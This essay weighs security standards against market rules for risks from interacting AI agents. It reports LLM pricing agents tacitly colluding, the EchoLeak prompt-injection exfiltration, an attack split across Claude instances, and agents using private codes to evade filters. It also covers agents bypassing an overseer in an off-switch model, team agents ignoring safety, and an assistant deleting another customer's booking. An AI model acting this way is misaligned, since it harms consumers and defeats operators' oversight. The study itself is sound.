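# Population-level risks from AI agents: security standards or market and mechanism design?

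## The question and the terms it uses

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model, usually a large language model (LLM), that plans, acts through software tools and observes the results in a loop, with limited human direction. Businesses and consumers use agents to write code, answer customers, set prices and, lately, to buy and sell. When agents that work for different people meet, their interactions can cause harm even though each agent works as its operator intended. One broad view is that such harm calls for more and better security for every system, including verified identities, narrow permissions, monitoring and incident response. The other is that it calls for rules on the interactions themselves, like those that economists write for auctions and financial regulators impose on exchanges.

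### A pricing case

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) simulates a market in which two competing firms each delegate pricing to a separate LLM agent. After every round, each agent sees both firms' prices and the demand for its own product. Each is instructed in everyday language to maximise its firm's long-term profit, with no mention of collusion or retaliation. The agents are not told that the competitor is a computer program, and they can communicate only through prices. They quickly reach prices well above the competitive level. In a 2026 revision of the paper, the result also holds with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model than any available for the first version.

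*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, describes the same problem in an online marketplace. Several large businesses sell the same kinds of consumer goods, each through a sales agent instructed to maximise its margin. Over many price changes, each agent finds that rivals match price cuts and often follow price rises. Prices settle far above the competitive level, and customers pay the difference. Suppose that a security auditor then checks every seller. The auditor would find nothing to report, because each agent has authenticated itself to the marketplace, no attacker has compromised any of them, and each has changed only the prices it had permission to change.

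It is hard to say which rules the sellers broke. None of them violated a security policy. The main US statute against price-fixing, Section 1 of the Sherman Act, requires a "meeting of the minds", and none took place in the simulated market. Glad, who leads criminal antitrust enforcement at the US Justice Department, repeated that requirement in a May 2026 speech, *Old Crime, New Code*. The British prohibition also requires an agreement or a "concerted practice", but Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) may be able to remedy coordination through a market investigation without establishing that the firms reached any understanding, according to its *AI and collusion* (2026). The marketplace's own terms of participation, in the Australian example, forbid collusion by sellers and their agents. The sellers probably broke those terms, but the breach is hard to prove afterwards because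 they exchanged no messages.

Economists call this tacit collusion, which means coordinating on an outcome that harms others without any explicit agreement. It is an example of a population-level risk, a risk that depends on how agents interact and that nobody could identify by examining any single agent.

### Agents, principals and where they meet

An agent runs in a loop, unlike a chatbot that answers one question and stops. As Reid and colleagues describe it, the model works out a next step, surrounding software turns that step into an action (such as a database query or a price change) and returns the outcome to the model, and the cycle repeats. A principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts, such as the retailer for a pricing agent or the shopper for a shopping agent. An agent population consists of many agents with different principals that interact directly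 or through a shared environment. The pricing agents interacted only through the environment, since each saw the other's prices but never received a message. A company that runs a hundred coding agents of its own has many agents but a single principal, who can switch them all off, which makes its problems easier to govern, though not trivial.

Agents with different principals can meet on a platform or marketplace whose operator sets terms for everyone, or on the open internet, where no one does. They increasingly interact through shared specifications called interaction protocols, such as MCP, which connects agents to tools, and A2A, which connects them to one another. As an organisation's agents operate further from its own systems, it can see less of the agents they deal with and do less about them.

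Automated systems have competed with each other longest in pricing. *Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on collusion among LLM agents, cites 2016 research that found automated repricing programs were widespread on Amazon Marketplace, so a substantial share of the competition there was already between bots. Companies are now starting to use language models for pricing too. Fish and colleagues list Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Xianyu, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace, among the companies that have recently adopted generative AI pricing tools.

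Shopping agents are newer. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that in 2026 Walmart announced a partnership with Google's Gemini assistant, Target let customers buy products through ChatGPT, and in November OpenAI introduced a "Wallet" that lets an agent pay within limits set by its user. The agents are still unreliable. Visa sent 22 of them on 15 trips each to buy a television, a laptop and a hair appliance, and only 57% of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion. Sales are also small. Stripe, a payment company, recorded $20 million in orders placed by AI agents over the Black Friday weekend, according to *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026); a year earlier it had processed $40 billion in all payments over the same days.

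In those examples an agent mostly deals with a shop, but *Project Deal* (Anthropic, 2026) tested a market with agents on both sides. Sixty-nine Anthropic employees told the company's Claude model which belongings they would sell and what they might like to buy, and each received an agent with $100 to spend. The agents haggled for a week without human intervention and struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees later exchanged the goods in person. In parallel runs, Anthropic gave some participants a weaker model. Those participants got measurably worse prices but did not seem to notice when surveyed afterwards. No agent malfunctioned there either, and the disadvantage became visible only when someone compared deals across the whole market.

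Connections of this kind are still rare inside companies. Industry representatives whom Reid and colleagues consulted in mid-2026 described mostly internal productivity agents, plus customer-facing agents with a narrow remit and strict limits. Few organisations were deliberately linking agents across business functions. Agents still met when those working for different employees edited the same document or calendar, or when a consumer's personal agent acted as a "user" of a company's customer service.

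A population can also be less varied than its number of principals suggests. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together held more than 84% of the global market for AI agents in May 2026, according to *Opinion 26-A-05 of July 17, 2026* (2026) from the Autorité de la concurrence, the French competition authority. Thousands of rival businesses may therefore be running agents that use models from the same three suppliers and have the same blind spots.

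Automated pricing is an established practice, but large populations of LLM agents trading with one another are still mostly a forecast. Much of the current work on the subject is preparation for them. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026), which announced up to $10 million in grants together with several other funders, predicts that "millions of AI agents" from different organisations will soon be transacting.

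### Two toolkits

Security work begins with an asset, meaning something worth protecting, and a threat to it. For a retailer's pricing agent, the asset might be the account that can change prices, and the threat might be an outsider who plants instructions in a web page that the agent reads. The retailer responds with security controls, which are measures that prevent, detect or limit compromise or misuse. It might give the agent access only to the price list (least privilege), cap the size of any one price change, and log every action. A named person is accountable for the risk, and an auditor checks that the controls exist and work. A security standard is a published, checkable set of such controls and processes that an organisation can adopt or be audited against. This method is practical because each organisation can start immediately, without anyone else's consent. However, it assesses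 each organisation separately, and in the pricing case every retailer passes.

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies how to choose the rules of an interaction so that self-interested participants produce a desired outcome. A designer identifies the participants and what each gains from each outcome, assumes they will pursue those gains, and works out the equilibrium that a given set of rules leads to. An equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which no participant can do better by changing only its own.

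An invented example shows why high prices can be an equilibrium. Two sellers each choose a high or low price every week. If both choose high, each earns 10. If both choose low, each earns 5. If one undercuts the other, it earns 15 and the other earns 2. In a single week, the only equilibrium is low prices, because the low price earns more whatever the rival does. Over many weeks, with no known final week, high prices can also be an equilibrium. If a seller expects the rival to respond to any cut with low prices from then on, it can earn 10 every week by keeping its price high, or 15 once and 5 every week after by cutting. By the third week, cutting has earned a total of 25, compared with 30 for keeping the price high. The sellers don't need to communicate, and neither has misused anything. Restoring low prices requires changing what the sellers gain or what they can observe. One way is a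 market rule, which binds all participants in a shared venue, such as an entry condition, a fee, a penalty or a trading halt.

Mechanism designers especially value rules that are incentive-compatible, which means that each participant does best for itself by behaving as the designer intends. The standard example is a sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. If a lamp is worth $60 to a bidder, bidding $50 would not lower the price she pays if she wins, and it would lose her the lamp to a rival who bids $55. Bidding $70 would change the result only if the highest rival bid were between $60 and $70, and she would then pay more than the lamp is worth to her. Her best plan is to bid exactly $60 whatever the others do, so nobody has to check that her bid is honest. Few security controls have this property, and most depend on the organisation that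 installs them wanting them to work.

### Three senses of "belongs to"

To say that a risk "belongs to" security or to economics can be a claim about which tool reduces the harm, which institution has the authority to impose that tool, or which profession has the knowledge to recognise the harm and design the remedy. People easily shift between these claims, but in the pricing case the tool, the institution and the profession do not all belong to the same field.

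In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) added an instruction against collusion to the prompts of simulated pricing agents, and prices fell close to cost. Because the instruction is applied inside each agent, it is much closer in form to a security control than to a market rule. The CMA already advises businesses to consider explicit constraints of this kind. If "belongs to" were only about what works in a simulation, the security side would have a decent claim to collusion, even though collusion looks like its weakest case.

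Any seller could add the instruction, but sellers profit from collusion while customers bear the cost. Economists call a cost that falls on people who did not choose the action an externality. Reid and colleagues therefore conclude that the marketplace's shared agreement has to make agent-level controls against collusion mandatory. Competition authorities also have power over sellers, and in Britain they can fine a business that breaks competition law up to 10% of its annual turnover. A seller's own security team has no such authority over other sellers. Keppo and colleagues doubt that anyone can currently monitor and verify what instructions sellers give their agents, so even a mandate may be hard to enforce.

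An economist is needed to judge whether a price is above the competitive level, and an engineer to work out from an agent's logs why the agent held it there. Companies tend to employ them in different departments. Glad warned that some firms will have an AI governance process covering privacy, cybersecurity, bias and operational risk in which nobody asks with enough rigour whether a tool helps competitors coordinate. The same speech describes a remedy that draws on both fields. Under a settlement of November 2025, RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, may use only rental data at least twelve months old, may not report rents for any area smaller than a state, and must accept a court-appointed monitor. Antitrust lawyers obtained those terms, but security engineers use similar controls, limiting a system's inputs and outputs and having outsiders inspect it.

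The division is different for other risks, such as a malicious instruction that copies itself from agent to agent. Security engineers clearly have the relevant expertise, but only the operator of the shared platform can confine all agents to monitored channels, which is one useful defence.

### Who stands where

Few authors hold only one of the two views, and they differ more in what they work on than in what they claim. Most practical guidance takes the security approach. *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom*, a November 2025 essay, observes that a web search for the risks of agentic AI mostly returns advice on how an organisation can defend itself. The essay attributes this to money, because organisations pay for their own protection and the consultancies and cloud companies that write the advice compete for that business. That explanation is plausible but a little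 uncharitable, since a single organisation is also the only reader that can act on such advice immediately. The essay says governments are responsible for preventing systemic risks. *Institutional AI* is closer to the market-design view and proposes governing collusion among agents through public rules for the market they share.

Most of the remaining work mixes the two approaches. The essay that assigns systemic risk to governments also suggests a universal identification system for agents, which is something security engineers would build. Reid and colleagues list controls for the deploying organisation, the agreement among participants and the shared infrastructure, often for the same failure. The grant programme that Google DeepMind announced covers both virtual marketplaces as test environments and stress tests of identity and reputation protocols. Many of the people involved come from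 two research fields. Multi-agent security studies threats that arise or grow through interactions among agents, and cooperative AI studies how AI systems and people can reach jointly beneficial outcomes and avoid conflict and harmful collusion. Researchers in the two fields read some of the same papers, but those in multi-agent security start by picturing an attacker, while those in cooperative AI start by picturing a bad equilibrium.

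## What makes a risk a property of the population

Researchers who begin by modeling an attacker and those who begin by modeling a bad equilibrium agree that a group of agents can fail even when every member passes inspection. This makes safety non-compositional. A property is compositional if a group has it whenever all its members do. For example, if every agent in a group writes only in English, so does the group.

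### A definition

In a group of agents A₁, …, Aₙ, each agent Aᵢ has a specification Sᵢ, which lists what its operator requires of it. P is something that people want from the group, such as competitive prices. The failure of P is a population-level risk if every Aᵢ can satisfy its Sᵢ while the agents together violate P.

This needs two restrictions. First, a tester must be able to check the specification by examining one agent. Otherwise, a seller's specification could require that "prices in this market stay competitive". Every collusive market would then contain an agent in breach, and no risk would count as population-level. Second, someone must write the specification in advance. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, points out that if nobody fixes the intention behind an AI system beforehand, people can later describe almost any harm as unintended. Similarly,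 an auditor who wrote the specification after a group failure could always blame some individual agent.

Driving on the left is safe and so is driving on the right, but a mixture is not. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) tested a similar mixture in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on the American convention of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle and another on an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. In 40 simulated scenes, the pair failed to clear a path 31 times, even though each copy was following its own rule. A pair without this training failed twice. GPT-3.5 is a very old model, and newer ones might agree on a side by talking, if they had time.

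*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) formalizes this for capabilities. A set of capabilities is safe if no combination of its members leads to something forbidden. If a forbidden capability f becomes available only to someone who has both u₁ and u₂, then {u₁} and {u₂} are each safe but {u₁, u₂} is not, so safe sets are not closed under union. For example, u₁ might be permission to read a payroll file and u₂ permission to send email outside the company. An agent with only one of these permissions can't leak the payroll, but two agents that hold one each can leak it if they can talk to each other.

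Spera, who has a provisional patent on the method, acknowledges that the mathematics is old and that security researchers have studied this kind of privilege escalation for decades. The structure seems to be common. Of 900 recorded runs from two public benchmarks of tool-using AI, 42.6% included a step that needed several prerequisites at once, though this figure doesn't measure how often the result is dangerous.

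The same framework shows that non-compositional risks can still be analysed. A group is unsafe exactly when its pooled capabilities include one of the minimal unsafe sets, so anyone with a list of those sets and knowledge of every agent's capabilities can check whether the group is safe. Compiling the list is computationally hard in general, but it only has to be done once. The practical obstacle is that when the agents have different principals, there may be nobody who knows what all of them can do.

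Spera's model covers only some population-level risks. In the pricing case, meeting each other changed which permitted prices were profitable for the sellers to choose, but it gave them no new capability.

### Failure modes and risk factors

The most widely used taxonomy comes from Hammond and colleagues, who sort failures by the agents' goals and by how people want the agents to behave. Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate among agents that share a goal, as in the driving experiment. Conflict is a failure to cooperate among agents whose goals differ but overlap, when at least one agent could have done better without any other doing worse. The mildest example in Hammond and colleagues' report is an AI assistant that books a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later. Collusion is cooperation where people wanted competition, as in the pricing case.

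Seven risk factors can lead to these failures:

- Information asymmetries: agents know different things and may gain by hiding or misrepresenting them.
- Network effects: a small change in some agents, or in who is connected to whom, greatly changes how the group behaves.
- Selection pressures: training and competition favour agents with undesirable dispositions.
- Destabilising dynamics: agents that adapt to one another create feedback loops.
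- Commitment and trust: agents that cannot make credible promises miss deals that would benefit them all.
- Emergent agency: a group acquires goals or capabilities that none of its members has.
- Multi-agent security: the connections among agents create new vulnerabilities and new kinds of attack.

Security is thus only one of seven factors, and most of the others can operate without an attacker. The research field of the same name is broader. In *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025) include covert collusion and cascading failures in the field, which would bring much of the taxonomy under security. Schroeder de Witt is an author of both documents, so they hardly represent rival camps, but they use the word differently. Calling something "a security problem" is therefore uninformative until the speaker explains how broadly they are using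 the term.

### Four kinds of cause

Sorting risks by how the harm starts is more helpful for choosing between security standards and market rules than the taxonomy, which was not built to show who could intervene. Under the taxonomy, a pricing cartel and a pair of agents exchanging hidden messages to evade a monitor are both collusion, but different people would have to deal with them.

| Cause | Is there an attacker? | Does anyone break a rule? | Could a single party stop it? |
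|---|---|---|---|
| An attack that spreads | Yes | Yes | Only if all the agents use a channel that it controls |
| Correlated failure | Not necessarily | Usually not | Often the shared supplier |
| A bad equilibrium | No | Often not | A platform or regulator, perhaps; no participant gains by trying |
| An externality that accumulates | No | Usually not | The owner of the overloaded resource, if there is one |

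In an attack that spreads, someone plants a malicious instruction or a false belief in one agent, which passes it to others. Each operator can protect its own agents, but their safety also depends on whether other operators protect the agents they interact with.

Correlated failure happens when agents that share a model, a supplier or a source of data go wrong together. Hammond and colleagues list it under network effects, although the agents need not be in contact. The supplier can often repair the flaw for everyone at once, so this is the easiest of the four to fix once someone notices it. Customers can protect themselves by using a different supplier from everyone else, but this is hard when three companies dominate the market.

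A bad equilibrium is one that harms the agents themselves or somebody else. The table's last column needs some care here. A colluding seller could bring prices down by undercutting its rivals, but it would lose money by doing so. With a shared resource, even a willing participant may achieve nothing. Hammond and colleagues describe GovSim, a 2024 benchmark in which LLM agents fish a shared lake, graze a common pasture or manage industrial pollution. Fifteen models took part, and even the most advanced kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of runs. An agent that cuts its own catch leaves more fish for the others to take. (Some of those collapses may reflect poor planning by the models and not an equilibrium.)

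An accumulating externality can arise without any agent acting strategically. Each act does negligible harm and the agents may be unaware of one another, but the total harm crosses a threshold. Großmann gives the example of public comments, applications and legal filings. Anyone could always have submitted hundreds of them, but the time and cost discouraged it. AI removes that obstacle, and the volume can overwhelm offices designed for human-scale input. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) suggests that agents could come to interact with each other more than people interact with each other or with agents, in which case many other institutions would have the same problem.

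### Three hard cases

Real cases don't always fall under one cause. Suppose a booking site can handle 1,000 requests a minute. If 200 shopping agents each check it four times a minute, they make 800 requests and the site works. If another 100 agents join them, the total reaches 1,200 and the site fails for everybody. This looks to the site's engineers like a denial-of-service attack, in which someone deliberately floods a server, but nobody intended it and each agent makes only four requests a minute. It is an accumulating externality, and the site can stop it by limiting or charging for requests.

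Now suppose that agents try more often when their requests fail, because the most persistent agent gets the table. Then the overload is also a bad equilibrium, since an agent that holds back only loses its place. A cap on each agent would still work if the site can tell whether a thousand agents belong to a thousand people or to one. A public office has less freedom than a booking site, because it may have a duty to consider every application.

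When copies of one model make the same mistake, the risk is harder to classify, because the mistake is sometimes just an ordinary defect that occurs many times. If each copy's error harms only its own user, and the total harm is just the sum of these harms, a regulator can learn most of what it needs to know by testing one copy.

A risk becomes a property of the population when people rely on the copies not to fail together. Suppose a payment goes through only if three agents approve it, and each wrongly approves 1% of fraudulent payments. If their errors are independent, all three approve one fraudulent payment in a million. If they run on the same model and always err on the same payments, they approve one in a hundred. The risk depends on how the agents' errors are related, which a test of one agent cannot show because each agent has the same 1% error rate in both cases. *Lessons from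 Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) therefore recommends always running a monitoring system on a different model from the agents it monitors, ideally one from a different family.

The third case is a harmful task that an attacker splits into harmless-looking parts and hands to several agents. Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 that a hacking group had done this with Claude in an espionage campaign. The case has the same structure as Spera's example, in which neither u₁ nor u₂ is a problem alone. The attacker breaks rules, but no agent sees anything to refuse. Nothing spreads from agent to agent, and strictly speaking the agents are not a population, because they all serve one principal.

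The case still fits better with spreading attacks than with the other three causes, because in both an adversary exploits the fact that each defender sees only part of the activity. If one company's model handles all the requests, that company could in principle connect them and stop the attack, but if the attacker uses several suppliers, each may see too little to be suspicious.

### Does "emergent" just mean "not yet analysed"?

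Writers on this subject often call a group failure "emergent". A sceptic can reply that people mostly use the word when they have stopped investigating. On this view, better tests of single agents, with longer tasks, awkward incentives and messages from simulated colleagues, would show that most population-level risks are ordinary product defects.

The sceptic has considerable evidence. *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026) cites research that traced the failures of LLM teams to poor specification, coordination and checking of finished work, which are familiar problems in any engineering project. Großmann, who argues that alignment does not compose, reviews several recent experiments on groups of agents and concedes that none established that the agents were perfectly aligned beforehand. Anderson accepts that single-agent tests might in theory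 bring out the same worrying behaviour, but adds that they cannot show how a larger group would evolve.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that offers some support to each side. The researchers asked Anthropic's models to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The instructions set a safety goal of catching at least 95% of cases and a business goal of keeping the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both goals, so the builder had to choose between them. The builder was either a single agent or a team of one project manager and eight coders, all running on the same model.

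When a team of agents running Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, built the program, the share of sepsis cases it caught was 59 percentage points lower than when a single agent built it. The gap was about 35 points for the next two models and 5 or less for the two weakest. On another task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five. Testing only single agents would not have revealed these gaps.

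Srinivasan and colleagues then read the transcripts, with the help of another model, to find the cause. Agents in teams were less likely to test the assembled program, and those that noticed a danger often left it alone because it lay outside their assigned task. Psychologists call the same behavior in bystanders diffusion of responsibility. A group chat and mutual review didn't reliably help, but it worked to put one coder in charge of safety, with authority to change any file, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements for the whole system.

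The sceptic is right that the failure stopped being mysterious once someone analysed it, but that person analysed the team as a whole. The remedy also came from someone with authority over all nine agents, whereas rival retailers' agents have no shared manager.

In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) prove that individually corrigible agents can be collectively incorrigible. An agent is corrigible if it is willing to let people stop or correct it. The proof builds on a 2017 model in which an agent can act at once, wait for a human's approval or switch itself off. The agent has more reason to wait when it is unsure whether its action would do good, because the human will probably block a harmful one. It has less reason to wait when it is confident or thinks the human makes mistakes. If the agent's estimate of the action's value follows a normal distribution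 with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and β measures how erratic the human is, the agent prefers to wait, or is indifferent, exactly when μ lies between −σ²/2β and σ²/2β.

In one example, two agents each control one advertising campaign for the same firm, and one marketing manager oversees both. Each agent expects its own campaign to earn 0.48 and the other's to lose 0.48. With σ = β = 1, the threshold is 0.5. Since 0.48 is below it, either agent would wait for the manager if the other were switched off. If both campaigns run, they share a fixed budget, with 40% going to the first and 60% to the second. An agent that waits now risks the manager running only the other campaign. If the second agent launches without asking, the first expects −0.10 from launching too and −0.18 from waiting. If the first launches without asking, the second expects 0.10 from launching too and 0.03 from waiting.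 In the only equilibrium where neither agent randomises, both launch without asking the manager.

I would not lean heavily on those numbers.

The mean of 0.48 is just below the threshold, and the payoffs differ by hundredths. The result also requires a fallible overseer, since waiting is never the worse choice with full certainty and a perfectly rational human. If the two campaigns' profits were added together, corrigibility would compose for any number of agents. But even a 0.15 bonus for running both campaigns would push an agent that expected 0.4 from its own campaign over the threshold. Agrawal and colleagues report finding the same failure under many other ways of combining the profits. Their theorem is about idealised agents that maximise expected value, and LLM agents may behave differently.

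An earlier version of the paper has a simpler example with two principals. Two countries each have an AI system that responds to cyberattacks. Agrawal and colleagues assign each country a payoff of 6 if both systems wait for human approval and 3 if both act immediately. If only one system acts, its country gets 4 and the other gets 2. Each country therefore does better if its system does the same as the other's, getting 6 rather than 4 when the other waits and 3 rather than 2 when the other acts. Both waiting and both acting are equilibria, and the same two systems could end up in either.

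This is hard for the sceptic to answer. Thorough testing of one system, with simulated opponents of every kind, would show that it waits if it expects its opponent to wait and acts if it expects its opponent to act. That description of the system is complete and correct, but we can't predict from it which outcome will occur.

Some experiments support the same point. Großmann cites a 2026 study by Bajaj and colleagues that found that changing the order in which agents interacted substantially altered their collective decisions, even with the same models and prompts. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) cites earlier findings that groups of LLM agents can develop biases that no individual member shows.

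Better models will probably eliminate some population-level risks. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to decline as agents get better at communicating and at reasoning about one another. They do not expect the same of conflict and collusion, where the agents' objectives are at odds with the outcome people want and greater capability may make the result worse.

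## What security standards for agents require and where their reach ends

The case for handling population-level risks through security standards has three premises:

1. Attacks on agents are the nearest danger.
2. Security standards already have authors, auditors and adopters, so they can take effect quickly.
3. A market rule works only if the agents it governs are authenticated and no attacker controls them.

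If all three are true, it makes sense to extend security standards first and leave market rules for later. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) comes fairly close to this position. Australia's cyber agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, wrote this guidance with its counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies tell organisations to manage AI security within their existing cyber security frameworks, because AI systems are software running on networks and face many of the same threats as other software.

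### Attacks as the nearest danger

In December 2025, OWASP, a non-profit best known for its lists of common software vulnerabilities, published a list of the ten main security risks of agentic applications. The announcement, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), attaches a named incident to six of the ten. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) explains a variant of one of these incidents, EchoLeak. An attacker sends a company an email containing hidden instructions. When an employee later asks Microsoft's Copilot assistant to summarise the thread, Copilot also sends earlier emails and attachments outside the company, without the employee having to click on anything.

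This is good evidence that attacks on individual agents are already happening, but the evidence for attacks on populations is weaker. The announcement names no incident for four of the entries, including the two most directly about interaction (insecure communication between agents and cascading failures). Sotiropoulos illustrates cascading failures with a hypothetical in which one agent in a company's cyber defences mistakes harmless traffic for an attack, other agents accept the alert, and together they shut down the company's network.

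The record of incidents probably also exaggerates the share of harm that attackers cause, because some harms are easier to notice than others. A company whose emails leak has a good chance of finding out and has someone to blame, while a shopper who overpays because two pricing agents have stopped competing has no reason to suspect anything. Automated pricing is already well established, so the danger of collusion between algorithms may be no further off than the danger of attacks on them.

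Security agencies are also paying attention to harm that involves no attacker. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate commented on a news report about an AI assistant that had booked gym classes for its user further ahead than the gym allowed. The assistant had also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't undo it. The agency treated the case as an example of the misaligned behaviour its guidance warns about.

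Ordinary access control would probably have prevented it, since the booking system should never have let one customer delete another's place. But suppose the gym fixes this and every member gets an agent that books as soon as booking opens. No agent would exceed its permissions, and the members with the fastest agents would get the places. The gym would then need a different way to allocate places, such as a lottery, but a security audit wouldn't identify that need.

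### Standards that people already use

The second premise is the strongest of the three. An organisation can start securing its agents with frameworks its staff and auditors already know. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body of leading AI developers, describes several older frameworks as still relevant to the infrastructure that agents run on. One is ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for managing information security, against which independent auditors certify organisations.

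New guidance also spreads quickly. According to Sotiropoulos and colleagues, Microsoft and NVIDIA have cited OWASP's earlier work on agents in their own guidance, and GoDaddy has put its proposed naming service for agents into production. None of this required a new law or the agreement of competitors.

Work on security standards for agents is least finished where it deals with many agents. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls that US federal agencies must use. In August 2025 it proposed "control overlays" for AI. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* describes an overlay as a fully specified set of controls made by tailoring a general baseline, here to a particular use of AI. The five proposed uses included single agents and multi-agent systems.

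The project's page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, still listed multi-agent systems as a "proposed use case" in October 2026. The only overlay text it offered was an annotated outline for predictive AI, from January. (The project was originally called COSAiS. NIST renamed it because an executive order of September 2026 requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The new name doesn't mean that the controls are for superhuman systems.)

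Auditors also lack good tests. According to the allied guidance, existing evaluations of agents are sensitive to small changes in wording and only partly reflect real conditions, which can make reliable validation "nearly impossible". An auditor can still confirm that a company keeps logs and restricts permissions, but confirming that these controls will make a group of agents behave well is much harder.

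### What a market rule takes for granted

The third premise is easiest to see in the second-price auction described earlier. A bidder who values the lamp at $60 bids $60 and would pay only the next-highest bid of $50. Suppose the seller can read the sealed bids and register a fake bidder. He adds a bid of $59, and the real bidder pays $59. If she expects this, bidding her true value is no longer her best plan, so the auction loses the property that made it attractive. Keeping bids secret and checking that bidders are real are both security controls.

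Penalties have similar requirements. A regulator can't fine a colluding seller without knowing whose agent set the price. If an attacker has taken over the agent, fining its owner might encourage better protection but won't deter the attacker.

This shows that many market rules need security, but not that security is enough or that market rules should wait until it is finished. Some rules need little security. A booking site that charges a cent per request needs a working payment system, but doesn't need to know whether a thousand requests come from one person or a thousand. A trading halt doesn't need to distinguish honest agents from hijacked ones, because it stops both.

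Security in turn depends on incentives, because organisations install the controls that benefit them. Some controls can also make a bad equilibrium more stable. In the invented example of two sellers, high prices last because each seller can see a price cut and respond to it. In a larger market where sellers trade anonymously, verified identities could help them identify and retaliate against a rival that cut its price.

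### Which interactions the documents cover

Most of the recent documents discuss interaction between agents, usually as a cascade. The allied guidance describes a cascade within one system, where separate agents plan a task, retrieve information and carry out the work. A small flaw makes them keep replanning and handing vague subtasks to each other until the system runs short of resources. Some agents then invent outputs, which others accept as true. In this state, an agent picks a malicious tool, which compromises another agent and gives the attacker access to sensitive data.

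The recommended controls follow from the scenario. Organisations should give every agent its own cryptographic identity, authenticate every message between agents, and isolate agents so that a failure in one can't easily spread to the rest. They should also log all exchanges and limit each agent's computing use.

This guidance covers more than making a single agent safe, although Reid and colleagues describe it that way. It warns that interactions among agents can become unstable, and that analysing components one at a time is "insufficient". It recommends System-Theoretic Process Analysis and refers readers to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for the method. Analysts map who controls what in a system and what feedback each controller receives, then ask when each control action would be unsafe. This can uncover dangers that no test of a component would reveal. However, rival retailers'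 agents have no common controller to map unless the analyst includes the marketplace operator or a regulator.

Work on agent security typically covers only systems that one operator controls. In *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents*, Wibowo and Polyzos (2026) call these closed multi-agent systems and distinguish them from open ones, in which agents from many developers find and deal with each other. They compare their survey of agent security with five others and judge that only one of the five covers open systems. The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, likewise limits the advice in its report on multi-agent risk to settings where one party controls how all the agents are configured and deployed.

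OWASP's *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (2025) applies the organization's general list of threats to agents that coordinate "to achieve shared or distributed goals". Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide*, checked the guide against 17 kinds of threat from research on multi-agent security. They found that it omitted ten and only partly covered the other seven. The omissions included agents that develop a private code to evade a filter, and attackers who split a harmful task among agents that each comply with their own rules.

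"Emergent collusion" is on their list as partly covered, but the term has a different meaning here than in economics. In their example, an agent that checks another agent's work always approves it, because both then appear more successful. This harms the company that runs the two agents, so it has every reason to stop them. In the pricing case, each company profits from the collusion and its customers pay higher prices. So even this extended list, by researchers who specialise in interactions, has no entry that clearly describes the pricing case.

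The newest of the US documents, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), departs furthest from treating security as defence against attackers. NIST wrote it with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency after incidents in which agents acted without authorisation during training or testing. It defines a "control incident" as one in which agents take significant actions that nobody instructed, and thereby compromise their operator's policies or controls. An action caused by an attacker's hidden prompt counts as instructed, and the document treats the prompt as a different kind of problem. One of its practices is to restrict communication between agents to intended channels "to prevent unauthorized coordination".

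In its brief, the Frontier Model Forum assigns duties to whoever controls each part of an agent. Developers train the model to resist malicious instructions, deployers restrict what it can reach, and users decide what permissions to grant. The Forum also mentions third parties such as merchants, who may be able to detect how much authority a visiting agent has. It acknowledges that human review of each output becomes impractical when agents work in parallel and influence one another.

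Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which its Infocomm Media Development Authority published in January 2026, is one of the few frameworks to discuss both cascades and unintended coordination. It is voluntary and addresses organisations that deploy agents.

More general AI standards also apply to agents. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) has a baseline standard for the cyber security of AI models and systems, which the allied guidance includes in its reading list. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how organisations manage AI, and they can be certified against it. Both standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

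The main documents on agents compare as follows.

| Document | Unit it addresses | Interaction risks it names | Main measures | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allied guidance led by the Australian Signals Directorate, May 2026 | An organisation that builds or uses agents | Cascades, compromised agents that spread false information, instability | Identities, least privilege, separation, logs, human approval | Voluntary |
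| OWASP Top 10, as summarised by Sotiropoulos, December 2025 | An agentic application | Forged messages, cascades, rogue agents that collude | Signed messages, narrow tool access, rate limits, monitoring | Voluntary |
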